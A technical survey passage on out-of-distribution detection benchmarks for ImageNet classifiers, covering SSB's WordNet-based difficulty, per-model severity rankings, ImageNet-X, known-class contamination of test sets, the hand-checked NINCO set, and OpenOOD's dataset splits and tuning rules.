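| Unknown class | To sea lion | To dalmatian | To truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aardvark | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Fur seal | 2 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
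| Hearse | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |

The aardvark ranks as the nearest and hardest class, although it is the only one of the three without a known sibling. Its total is low because it sits high in the tree, where paths are short. The hearse ranks as the easiest, even though it is right next to truck, because two of the three known classes are mammals. The real list has the same imbalance, since ImageNet-1K includes more than a hundred dog breeds, and the paths from them to any unknown mammal are fairly short.

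Distance to the single closest known class would fix the toy example, and Vaze and colleagues use a rule of that kind elsewhere in the SSB. Three of its parts cover the narrow domains of birds, cars and aircraft. Each bird species has a list of how often its photographs show each of 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues rank an unknown species by its similarity to the closest known one. They also tried a million ways of choosing the known species and kept the one that produced the hardest test. For aircraft, an unknown variant is easy if no known aircraft has the same manufacturer, and hard if a known one belongs to the same family. Cars were the most awkward, because two model years of the same car can count as different classes even if they look the same.

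The distances predict difficulty on average. The table gives AUROC for the maximum logit with a ResNet-50 and combines the medium and hard groups for birds and aircraft.

| Known classes | Easy unknown classes | Hard unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| 50 aircraft variants | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 78.7% | 72.8% |

On ImageNet, choosing closer classes lowered performance by about six points. When Vaze and colleagues raised the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000, performance fell by only about 0.6 points, so which classes are unknown matters far more than how many there are. The gap between the easy and hard sets is larger for birds and aircraft. This may be because similarity is measured better in those domains, but the domains differ in too many other ways to be sure. Even SSB-easy is not easy for a ResNet-50,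 so a network can evidently confuse classes that are far apart in WordNet.

WordNet distances also can't rule out ID contamination, which is a serious problem in SSB-hard.

### Difficulty ranked separately for each model

Galil and colleagues responded to the bias in ImageNet-O with a framework that builds a separate benchmark for each combination of classifier and score, rather than one hard set for all of them.

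They begin by removing the known classes from ImageNet-21K, along with broader and narrower terms. For example, they remove "bear" because "brown bear" is known. They also remove duplicates, such as a second class for "hen", and classes whose photographs tend to contain a known object, such as "pool table", since "pool ball" is known. They keep the viceroy butterfly, a near-perfect mimic of the monarch, which is a known class. Every model in the study classified more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Users who think this distinction is too fine for their task can exclude such classes.

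Each remaining class needs 200 images. The framework then works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on 150 images of each unknown class and average its confidence. This average is the class's severity, because confidence in a wrong answer makes the class hard to detect.
2. Sort the classes by severity and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list.
3. Take 11 windows at equal intervals, from the least severe (level 0) to the most severe (level 10).
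4. Measure AUROC at each level, using the 50 images of each class that played no part in the ranking.

If 11,000 unknown classes were left after filtering, there would be 10,001 windows, and level 5 would hold the classes ranked 5,001 to 6,000.

The results support the complaint about fixed hard sets. Across the 525 models, most unknown classes appeared at each of the 11 levels at least once, so a class that is very hard for one network can be very easy for another. A few classes, including the viceroy, were at level 10 for most or all models.

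The framework also shows differences that a single average would hide. The best version of CLIP beat 96% of the other models on mean AUROC but fell below the median at level 10, the hardest. Galil and colleagues suspect that similar class names are the reason, such as "viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly", which share a word. They conclude that a few levels are usually enough for choosing a model, because neighbouring levels rank the models in nearly the same order. The rankings agree less at the hard end, where level 10 has a rank correlation of 0.58 with level 5 and only 0.38 with level 0, so anyone who cares about the hardest cases would need to measure them directly.

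Zhang and colleagues object that the ranking is slow because it requires running each new combination of classifier and score on nearly all of ImageNet-21K. They also object that each combination gets its own test. Level 10 for MSP and level 10 for ASH contain different images, so it's unclear what comparing them means.

Galil and colleagues anticipated the second objection. Suppose model A scores 60% on the 1,000 classes that are hardest for A, and model B scores 55% on the 1,000 that are hardest for B. No other set of 1,000 classes is harder for A, so A scores at least 60% on B's hardest classes and therefore beats B on a shared set of images.

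The argument is sound, but it shows only that A is better where B is weakest. B might score 90% on the classes that are hardest for A. The argument also works only for the two ends of the scale, and it assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence have the lowest AUROC. For example, every ID image might get a confidence of 0.8, while the images in one unknown class all get 0.6 and those in another are split evenly between 0.99 and nearly zero. The first unknown class has the higher average, but the detector catches all of its images and only half of those in the second.

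Zhang and colleagues are right about leaderboards, where every entry needs the same test. But a test tailored to one model is more useful to an operator who runs only that model and wants to know which unknown classes it will fail to detect.

### Sibling classes within ImageNet

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, returned to splitting one dataset, at a much larger scale and with a rule for keeping the classes close. Their ImageNet-X splits the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, which fall under 558 immediate parents in WordNet. They divided each parent's children between ID and OOD, then balanced the result to get 500 classes and 25,000 test images on each side. For example, Dalmatian is ID and Great Pyrenees is OOD.

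Known and unknown images now come from the same collection and the same original selection of classes, so a detector gets little help from covariate shift. But the rule can't give every class a sibling on the other side of the known/unknown split, because with 558 parents for 1,000 classes, at least 116 parents must have only one child.

Noda and colleagues tested nine CLIP-based detectors, and the table gives AUROC for four of them. Like NegLabel, CLIPN and NegPrompt add text that represents unknown content, while MCM does not. The middle column mostly reflects SSB-hard, because it pools that set with NINCO, a much smaller one that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand.

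| Detector | Far-OOD sets | SSB-hard and NINCO | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% |

NegLabel was the best of the nine methods on the far-OOD sets and second to last on ImageNet-X. Eight of the nine scored higher on ImageNet-X than on the pooled near-OOD sets, even though ImageNet-X is made of sibling classes. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because ImageNet-X has half as many known classes and detection tends to get harder as the number of known classes grows.

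An ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier has trained on all 1,000 classes, including the 500 that this design treats as unknown, so researchers have to train a new backbone to use the benchmark. CLIP doesn't need retraining because it takes the list of known classes as text. But CLIP has very likely seen many captioned photographs of Great Pyrenees, so for CLIP "unknown" means only that the class name is missing from the list.

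Noda and colleagues also made a full-spectrum version by adding altered and restyled images to both halves. All nine detectors lost about four to seven points, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90). The ranking changed much more on wildlife camera photographs, where 91 randomly chosen species were known and the test included new camera locations. NegPrompt, the best detector on ImageNet-X, came last with 57.6%, and NegLabel came first with 78.7%. CLIP without extra training classified at most 15% of the known animals correctly, so this test measures both how well detectors handle similar unknown species and how well they work when the backbone barely recognizes the known ones.

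## Known-class objects in the test sets, and NINCO

When researchers pick unknown classes by name, as Vaze and colleagues did for SSB-hard, they assume that the photographs show no objects from the classes the classifier was trained on. To test this assumption, Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K and checked them by eye for objects from the 1,000 known classes, including objects in the background. They ignored the few images they couldn't decide about.

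| Test set | Content | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes in 50 hand-picked categories | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi from iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far away in WordNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close in WordNet | 41.6% |
| COOD | The filtered ImageNet-21K classes of Galil and colleagues | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
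| 360OpenSet | 360 classes from the 2010 ImageNet contest | 26.9% |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that misled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With a sample of 400, each share is uncertain by up to about five percentage points, so neighbouring rows may be in the wrong order, but the overall pattern is clear. In three of the sets, most of the supposedly unknown images show something the classifier should recognize. Both near-OOD and far-OOD sets have this problem, and Places is the worst even though its categories were picked by hand.

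### Categorical and incidental contamination

Bitterwolf and colleagues separate two causes. In one, categorical contamination, the supposedly unknown class is a known class or a subtype of one. Places has the categories "hayfield" and "cornfield", while ImageNet-1K has the classes "hay" and "corn". SSB includes the rainbow lorikeet, although "lorikeet" is a known class. Fungi, the largest group in Species, mostly coincide with the known class "mushroom".

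In incidental contamination, the class is unknown, but a photograph also shows a known object. For example, a picture of the sky has a plane in it, a table knife lies next to a plate, or the example of a "striped" texture is a zebra.

Other researchers had removed four of the 47 patterns in Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", because they matched known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known objects in 20.0% of the remaining images, compared with 25.6% before the removal, so most of the contamination in Textures is probably incidental.

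Better filtering of class names would reduce categorical contamination, but this is difficult with ImageNet-21K because it mixes broad and narrow classes, and the WordNet links between them are incomplete. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the hierarchy, but its pictures mostly show German shepherds, a known class. After careful filtering by Galil and colleagues, 38.2% of the images still showed a known class. Some showed oranges, because the filter had kept the class "orange tree".

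To check the images instead of the names, software would have to reliably find known objects in difficult photographs, which is already most of the task that the benchmark is supposed to test. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that building a clean and challenging test set requires checking the images by hand.

A classifier that outputs "plane" for a picture of the sky with a plane in the distance correctly labels something in the picture. A benchmark that counts this as a failure to detect an unknown input is measuring something else. For an operator who only cares about the main subject, the distant plane arguably shouldn't make the picture an ID image. That objection doesn't apply to categorical contamination, since a rainbow lorikeet is a lorikeet wherever it appears in the frame.

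### How a better backbone can get a worse score

One of the test photographs shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not a known class, with oranges in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a vision transformer (ViT) and the weaker ResNet-50 on it, scoring both by MSP. For both networks, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images was a probability of 38%. The ViT recognized the oranges with a confidence above the threshold, so the detector accepted the image and the benchmark counted an error. ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but with a confidence below the threshold, so the detector rejected the image and the benchmark counted a success.

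Suppose that 40 of the 100 images in an OOD test set contain a known object. A weak detector accepts 10 of those 40 and 20 of the 60 that are truly OOD, so its measured FPR@95 is 30%. A strong detector accepts 35 of the 40 and only 5 of the 60, so its measured FPR@95 is 40%, even though it wrongly accepts a quarter as many truly OOD images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect on real scores by comparing each sample before and after removing the images with known objects. The table shows FPR@95 for a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

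| Test set | Score | Original sample | Cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Places | Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | MSP | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Species | Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 16.3% |

The two detectors look equally good on the original Places sample, but Mahalanobis distance is ahead by eight points on the cleaned one. Contamination therefore made both detectors look worse than they were and hid most of the difference between them. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors were images that contained a known object.

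### What a perfect detector would score

A perfect detector accepts every image that shows a known class and rejects all others. Its result on SSB-hard would depend on how it scores the contaminated images. The simplest assumption is that it gives them the same range of scores as ordinary ID images.

In 58.4% of the image pairs that AUROC compares, the image from the OOD set is truly OOD and the perfect detector ranks the pair correctly. In the other 41.6%, both images are effectively ID, so it is right half the time:

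AUROC = 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 79.2%.

For FPR@95, the threshold accepts 95% of ID images and therefore also 95% of the contaminated ones, but none of the truly OOD images:

FPR@95 = 0.416 × 0.95 = 39.5%.

If the assumption held, no detector could legitimately do better than about 79% AUROC and 40% FPR@95 on SSB-hard. But Rozumnyi and colleagues reached 92.7% and 33.1% in 2026 with EVA02-L, a large pretrained classifier. Sampling error in the audit can't explain this, because a perfect detector could reach 92.7% only if fewer than 15% of the images were contaminated. The assumption must therefore be wrong. The MOS detector had already beaten the equivalent limit on Places in 2021, with an FPR@95 of 49.5% against a limit of 56.5%.

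It is possible to estimate how the contaminated images do behave, because Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested EVA02-L on the cleaned samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues released. If the clean images in the full SSB-hard behave like the cleaned sample, where the FPR@95 was 24.0%, then the share x of contaminated images that the detector accepts must satisfy

0.584 × 24.0% + 0.416 × x = 33.1%,

which gives x ≈ 46%. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for three other sets.

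| Test set | FPR@95 of a perfect detector, under the assumption | EVA02-L, full set | EVA02-L, cleaned sample | Estimated share of contaminated images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 56.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 36% |
| Species | 54.2% | 40.2% | 15.1% | 59% |
| SSB-easy | 50.7% | 30.0% | 7.3% | 50% |
| SSB-hard | 39.5% | 33.1% | 24.0% | 46% |

EVA02-L accepts the contaminated images far more often than truly OOD images, but only about half as often as ordinary ID images. These are rough estimates, because the cleaned samples contain only 151 to 208 images each. Rozumnyi and colleagues also report the best of 21 detectors separately for each column. Using the full set's best detector throughout could only raise the FPR@95 on the cleaned sample, which would lower the estimates in the last column.

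Contamination also hid most of the difference between SSB-easy and SSB-hard. EVA02-L's error rates on the full sets are only three points apart, but on the cleaned samples they are 7.3% for SSB-easy and 24.0% for SSB-hard. WordNet distance therefore predicts difficulty better than results on the full sets suggest.

Why would a detector reject so many images of known classes? The following reasons are inferences, and nobody has measured how much each contributes:

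- The known object is often small, partly hidden or in the background, whereas a typical ImageNet photograph shows its labelled object prominently. The features of the whole image may then mostly reflect the unknown subject.
- EVA02-L trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K, so it may have learned rainbow lorikeets as a class separate from lorikeets. This could matter a lot for SSB, which takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, but less for Places.
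- Places and Species come from other sources, and a detector may react to the change of source even when it could recognize the object.
- Picking the best of 21 detectors on a contaminated set favours detectors that reject known objects. On seven of the 11 sets, a different detector had the lowest FPR@95 after cleaning, although with such small samples some of these changes may be noise.

The same calculation for the Mahalanobis detector in the 2023 experiment gives an acceptance rate of about 75% for the contaminated images in both Places and Species. That is much higher than the rate for EVA02-L, so newer backbones do not necessarily lose more from contamination. The flying fox example shows how a benchmark can penalize a better network, but not that this happens on average.

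High scores on SSB-hard are still hard to interpret, because a detector can only get well above 79% by treating many photographs of known classes as more unusual than ordinary ID images.

### Building NINCO by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a test set called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they inspected every image themselves. Thirty-five of the classes come from Species, seven from a collection of food photographs and three from Places. The rest come from several smaller sources, including Flickr and a collection of objects found in nursing homes.

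Bitterwolf and colleagues first checked that each candidate class was unknown. An ImageNet class has several keywords, and its photographs often fit only some of them. The orangutan class lists both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus", the scientific name of the Bornean species alone. They therefore excluded anything that fits even one keyword, including the Sumatran orangutan. The northern elephant seal does count as unknown because it is not a sea lion. Sea lions have visible ears, among other differences.

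Then they went through the images of each class and removed any in which a known object was at least partly visible, along with any they weren't sure about. They also removed pictures that didn't show the named class itself, such as photographs of an animal's tracks or remains, which are common on iNaturalist.

Remembering 1,000 classes is hard, so the people checking the images saw a ViT's five most likely ID classes next to each one. This may slightly favour ViTs. Any known objects left in the test set are more likely to be ones that the ViT also missed, and a ViT-based detector would tend to reject those images, which would be scored as correct. The effect is probably small, because people looked at every image.

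A more basic limitation is that NINCO's classes are not a random sample. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge this and note that there is no way to draw randomly from all the concepts a classifier might be shown. They chose varied and challenging classes. NINCO therefore mixes close relatives of known classes, such as a fur seal, with subjects such as fireworks and forest paths. Its images also come from different sources than ImageNet's, so cleaning them doesn't remove covariate shift.

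### One error rate per class

Most benchmarks pool all their OOD images and report one FPR@95. For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues calculate it separately for each of the 64 classes and average the results, so every class counts equally regardless of its size. The largest class, a salamander called the two-toed amphiuma, has 176 images, and the smallest, the horse hoof clam, has 31.

A ViT with Mahalanobis distance accepted 121 of the 176 amphiumas (68.8%) and none of the 56 gramophones. Pooling the images of both classes gives an FPR@95 of 52.2% (121 of 232), while averaging over the classes gives 34.4%. Rozumnyi and colleagues average over images when they test on NINCO, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones.

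A single average can hide a serious weakness, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend also publishing the results for each class. The public NINCO repository contains a file with most of their results, which readers can search without running a model. The download also includes 2,715 clean images from 11 of the older test sets.

### Which detectors and backbones do well on NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 trained classifiers with 11 scoring rules, along with two versions of CLIP that had no ImageNet training. Four of the rules need a short introduction:

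- Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the average of all training images from the distance to the closest class average. An image that is unusual in a way unrelated to any class then gets less of a penalty.
- ViM measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features, and adds the result to the logits as an extra class.
- The cosine score compares the direction of the features with the direction of each class average and takes the closest match.
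- Relative cosine applies a softmax to those comparisons first.

Mahalanobis distance on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K was the best combination, with a mean FPR@95 of 27.5%. On the same backbone, relative Mahalanobis distance had 31.2%, ViM 32.6%, energy 36.9%, maximum logit 37.8% and MSP 51.9%. For 25 of the 26 classifiers, the best rule used the features directly.

A score that uses the features does not always beat MSP. The nearest-neighbour score uses them, but its mean FPR@95 on the ViT was 62.7%, worse than MSP's. Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on the backbone, and on a ResNet-50 its mean FPR@95 was 85.9%, compared with 72.4% for MSP. Only relative Mahalanobis distance and the two cosine scores improved on MSP fairly consistently across backbones. Maximum logit improved the ViT's average mainly by rejecting more images from the easier classes, and was no better than MSP on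 the hardest ones.

Pretraining had a large effect that depended on the kind of pretraining. The table compares ViTs of the same size that all finished training on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-12K is a large subset of ImageNet-21K that omits classes with few images.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on known classes | Mean FPR@95, MSP | Mean FPR@95, best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 69.5% | 57.1% |
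| ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% |
| CLIP | 86.2% | 64.9% | 53.7% |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-12K | 87.0% | 48.8% | 39.1% |

CLIP pretraining raised accuracy by five points but hardly improved the best detector. Adding a stage of training on ImageNet-12K labels improved detection much more, though it raised accuracy by less than a point. One plausible explanation is that training on thousands of fine-grained classes teaches a network to separate similar things better than training on captions does.

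Labels can't fully explain the results, because the training method matters too. DeiT3 is a ViT of the same size that was also trained on ImageNet-21K, but with a different recipe. With its best score, it had a mean FPR@95 of 47.7%, compared with 27.5% for the other ViT, even though DeiT3 was slightly more accurate. An EfficientNet trained on 300 million extra images also did slightly worse than the version trained without them (55.7% against 53.7%).

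With MSP, more accurate classifiers tended to detect unknown classes better, but this relation disappeared when Bitterwolf and colleagues used the best score for each network. BiT, a residual network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, was only 82.3% accurate, but with ViM it had a mean FPR@95 of 40.7%, compared with 53.7% for the best network without pretraining. CLIP without any ImageNet training did poorly on NINCO. Even the larger version, using the better of its scoring methods, had a mean FPR@95 of 67.1%.

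ImageNet-21K pretraining calls for the same caution here as with ImageNet-O, because most NINCO classes also appear in ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining helped about as much on the other classes as on the overlapping ones. Simple exposure to the classes is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, but 64 classes are too few to rule out a smaller effect.

### The hardest classes

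Even the best combination failed almost completely on some classes. The table gives its FPR@95 on five of them, and the known class that networks most often mistake each one for.

| Unknown class | FPR@95 | Usual confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

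Most people would also struggle to identify the fur seal, but the photographs contain enough information to do so. A ViT that classifies images into all the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of these pictures "fur seal" and 6% "sea lion". After a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K had specialized in the 1,000 known classes, a detector built on it still accepted nearly all of the pictures. Confusing donuts with bagels is harder to excuse, since few people would make that mistake.

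The difficulty of a class also depends on the backbone. With Mahalanobis distance, the ViT accepted 8% of the long-tailed silverfish and 2% of the fire extinguishers, while ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with the same pretraining data, accepted 92% and 74%. The score can matter just as much. On the ViT, switching from MSP to Mahalanobis distance cut the error on Windsor chairs from 97% to 15% but raised it on high heels from 46% to 80%. Someone who needs to detect a particular kind of unknown object therefore can't choose a detector by its average error.

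### Black, white and noisy images

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of synthetic images that any good detector should reject, which they call OOD unit tests. Some images are a single colour, such as black, white or grey. Others show coloured stripes, random noise, or noise smoothed into soft blobs. Each set has 400 images with the same sizes and file formats as ImageNet pictures.

They don't average these results with those for the photographs, because a serious fault, such as accepting 20% of single-colour images, would hardly show in an average over dozens of classes. Instead, a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images, and it should fail none of the tests. Users can choose a different limit. In practice, a broken camera or a covered lens can produce plain images like these.

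Some of the detectors that did best on photographs failed on single-colour images. ViM was one of the three best scores on the pretrained ViT, but it accepted every white image and 46% of the grey ones. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM and Mahalanobis distance both accepted all the black, white and grey images. On the ConvNeXt without pretraining, they accepted all single-colour images. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers, while each of the two cosine scores did so on only seven.

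Although MSP is a simpler score than Mahalanobis distance, it failed 11 of the 17 tests on the pretrained BiT network, while Mahalanobis distance failed none. The strongest detector on NINCO, Mahalanobis distance on the best ViT, also passed all 17. But results for one backbone predict little about another, so anyone who changes the network or the scoring rule has to run the tests again.

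## OpenOOD's datasets, splits and rules

Even with clean test images, detectors are hard to compare if every paper picks its own test sets, backbone and tuning procedure. Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers from leading machine learning conferences and found that researchers did not consistently pair the same OOD datasets with a given known dataset. Several papers used problematic data, such as the test sets with resizing artefacts.

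Researchers who can choose their own test sets can report only the ones on which their method does well. This is one of the complaints in *OpenOOD*, the 2022 paper on the suite's first version. Papers that use the same test sets may still prepare the images differently.

Tuning on the test data is a more serious problem. Many detectors have hyperparameters, settings that a person or a search procedure picks, such as the ceiling in ReAct. If researchers try many values on the OOD test images and report the best result, that result is too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues cite ODIN as one of several examples of this.

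### Version 1 and its nine benchmarks

The first version put 35 methods from neighbouring fields into one code library, with nine benchmarks:

- One for anomaly detection, MVTec-AD, has photographs from industrial inspection in 15 categories. The training images show no defects, and the 1,725 test images include both normal and defective items.
- Four for open-set recognition use the usual splits of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, along with six known and four unknown classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 50 of each from CIFAR-100.
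- Four for OOD detection use all of MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K as the known data and take the unknown images from other datasets.

MVTec-AD doesn't suit OOD detectors, because it has no set of known classes for a classifier to learn. Yang and colleagues included it mainly to check that their versions of the anomaly detection methods worked correctly.

Yang and colleagues had limited computing power, so they ran every method only once and tested no training methods on ImageNet. The data for methods that train on extra outlier images was also flawed, because they supplied the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as outliers when Tiny ImageNet was also a near-OOD test set for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues later wrote that this overlap had turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem.

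The test doesn't appear to have been trivial, though, since Outlier Exposure reached an AUROC of only 76.4% on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, compared with 86.9% for plain MSP. Because Tiny ImageNet shares some classes with CIFAR-10, the outlier training probably made the network less confident about known classes too. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the outliers were not purely OOD and that the methods had not been tuned for them.

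OpenOOD version 1.5 came out in June 2023, with a journal paper in 2024. This version focuses on OOD detection and has six benchmarks, two of them for full-spectrum detection.

### One submission on ImageNet-1K

Suppose a researcher wants to test ReAct under the v1.5 rules, with ImageNet-1K as the known data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a trained classifier. The usual choice is a ResNet-50 from torchvision, a public library of trained networks, which labels 76.2% of the known test images correctly. OpenOOD leaves ImageNet's 1.2 million training images unchanged, so researchers can test existing classifiers without retraining them.
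2. Choose the hyperparameters. For ReAct, this means trying several ceilings on 5,000 ID images and 1,763 OOD images from OpenImage-O, and keeping the one with the highest AUROC.
3. Fix that setting and score the 45,000 ID test images. Together with the 5,000 tuning images, they make up the official ImageNet validation set.
4. Score the OOD test images. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard (49,000 images) and NINCO (5,879). The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and the rest of OpenImage-O.
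5. Calculate AUROC for each OOD set against the same 45,000 ID images, then average the two near-OOD results and the three far-OOD results.

If a method changes the training, the researcher uses the network its inventors released. If they released none, the researcher trains the torchvision network for another 30 passes through the data. The results table also gives the accuracy on known classes, because a method that detects unknown images well may not be worth using if it makes the classifier less accurate.

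The averages give every dataset the same weight, whatever its size. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tested ReAct on these sets with their own way of choosing the ceiling. AUROC was 73.18% on SSB-hard and 81.69% on NINCO, so the near-OOD score is

(73.18 + 81.69) / 2 = 77.4%.

NINCO supplies only 11% of the near-OOD images. Pooling all the images would give

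0.893 × 73.18 + 0.107 × 81.69 = 74.1%.

Weighting NINCO and SSB-hard equally raises the near-OOD score by about three points and makes each NINCO image count as much as eight SSB-hard images. This is probably the better choice because NINCO is much less contaminated, but SSB-hard still determines half of the score.

### The smaller benchmarks

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues followed the same procedure with a smaller backbone, ResNet-18. They trained it three times for each method and reported the average, whereas the ImageNet-1K results come from a single network. Each CIFAR benchmark sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 ID test images for tuning.

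| Known data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | OOD images for tuning | OOD images for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes | TIN-597 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | The same 1,000 images | TIN-597 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out OpenImage-O images | ImageNet-800 |

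ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and takes much less compute to train on. It has the same OOD sets as ImageNet-1K, and Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing results on the two to see how well a method scales to more known classes. However, the official results use ResNet-18 for ImageNet-200 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

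ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K each have a full-spectrum version that keeps the same OOD images and adds ID images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths, and OpenOOD draws 10,000 images evenly from the 75 combinations. ImageNet-R shows the classes in other styles, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of photographs.

### Keeping the OOD classes apart

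If the training outliers for a method such as Outlier Exposure include fur seals and the test set does too, the network can learn to recognize fur seals like any other class, and the test no longer measures how it handles something unknown. Tuning on fur seals would leak information in the same way, though usually less of it. Version 1.5 therefore requires that the OOD training, tuning and test images have no classes in common. If Y stands for the set of classes in each group, the rule for the test classes is

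Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅ and Y_tuning ∩ Y_test = ∅,

where ∅ is the empty set.

Zhang and colleagues built the training outliers for the CIFAR benchmarks from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet. They used WordNet to remove 203 classes related to those in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which left the 597 classes of TIN-597. The ImageNet-200 benchmark uses the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes as training outliers. The ImageNet-1K benchmark has no outlier set because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to collect images that don't overlap with the test sets, and because no method that trains on outliers had yet worked at that scale.

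The rule keeps classes separate but allows training and test images to come from the same source. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet are both made up of ImageNet photographs, so when CIFAR is the known data, a network trained on TIN-597 could learn to detect what ImageNet pictures have in common. It would then do well on Tiny ImageNet without being better at recognizing unknown classes in general. The 20 tuning classes also come from Tiny ImageNet and could cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

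It's also unclear how strictly the no-overlap rule holds for the ImageNet tuning images. According to *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024), OpenImage-O contains 17,632 individually selected images, and the 1,763 tuning images are almost exactly a tenth of that. Zhang and colleagues state the rule for all the benchmarks, but they describe a split by class only for Tiny ImageNet. If they took a random tenth of OpenImage-O, many kinds of object would appear in both the tuning images and the remaining 15,869 test images.

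### Grouping ImageNet test sets by difficulty

Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR test sets by image content, but for ImageNet they put the test sets that were hardest for detectors in the near group. They then reported that the gap between the groups is often large, and took this as confirmation that the groups differ in difficulty.

That reasoning is partly circular, because sorting test sets by score guarantees that the low-scoring group has a lower average, whatever the reason for the low scores. If detectors had done badly on abstract paintings, this rule would have put the paintings in the near group even though they don't resemble any ImageNet class. Contamination can also lower a test set's score and so put it in the near group.

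OpenOOD's use of detector scores to group its ImageNet datasets doesn't determine whether the gap between the two groups will persist for detectors and backbones that weren't used in the grouping. There is also an independent reason to classify SSB-hard as near-OOD, since Vaze and colleagues chose its classes by their distance in WordNet. But the gap alone isn't evidence that similarity between classes causes the difficulty. Comparing SSB-easy with SSB-hard is a better test because those classes were chosen without detector scores.

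The 2022 version grouped the datasets differently. Yang and colleagues defined near-OOD sets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious covariate shift. For ImageNet, the near group consisted of Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, and the far group consisted of Textures, MNIST and SVHN. Version 1.5 moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far group and dropped Species, ImageNet-O, MNIST and SVHN. "OpenOOD near-OOD" results on ImageNet could therefore refer to either of two groups that have no dataset in common.

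This can reverse the order of two detectors. Both versions of OpenOOD tested MSP and the nearest-neighbour score (KNN) on a ResNet-50, with these near-OOD results:

| Score | AUROC, 2022 near group | AUROC, v1.5 near group |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| KNN | 80.8% | 71.1% |

KNN led MSP by more than 11 points on the old group and trails it by about five on the new one. Part of the reason is probably ImageNet-O, which is biased against MSP on a ResNet-50. A change in tuning could also have affected KNN's score, but MSP has no setting to tune, so its improvement is probably due to the choice of images.

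Test sets can be grouped without looking at detector scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured how far each OOD set lies from the known data in CLIP's feature space. They combined four distances: two between the overall distributions of features, one between images and the average of each known class, and one between images and the class names. They then grouped the datasets with a clustering algorithm.

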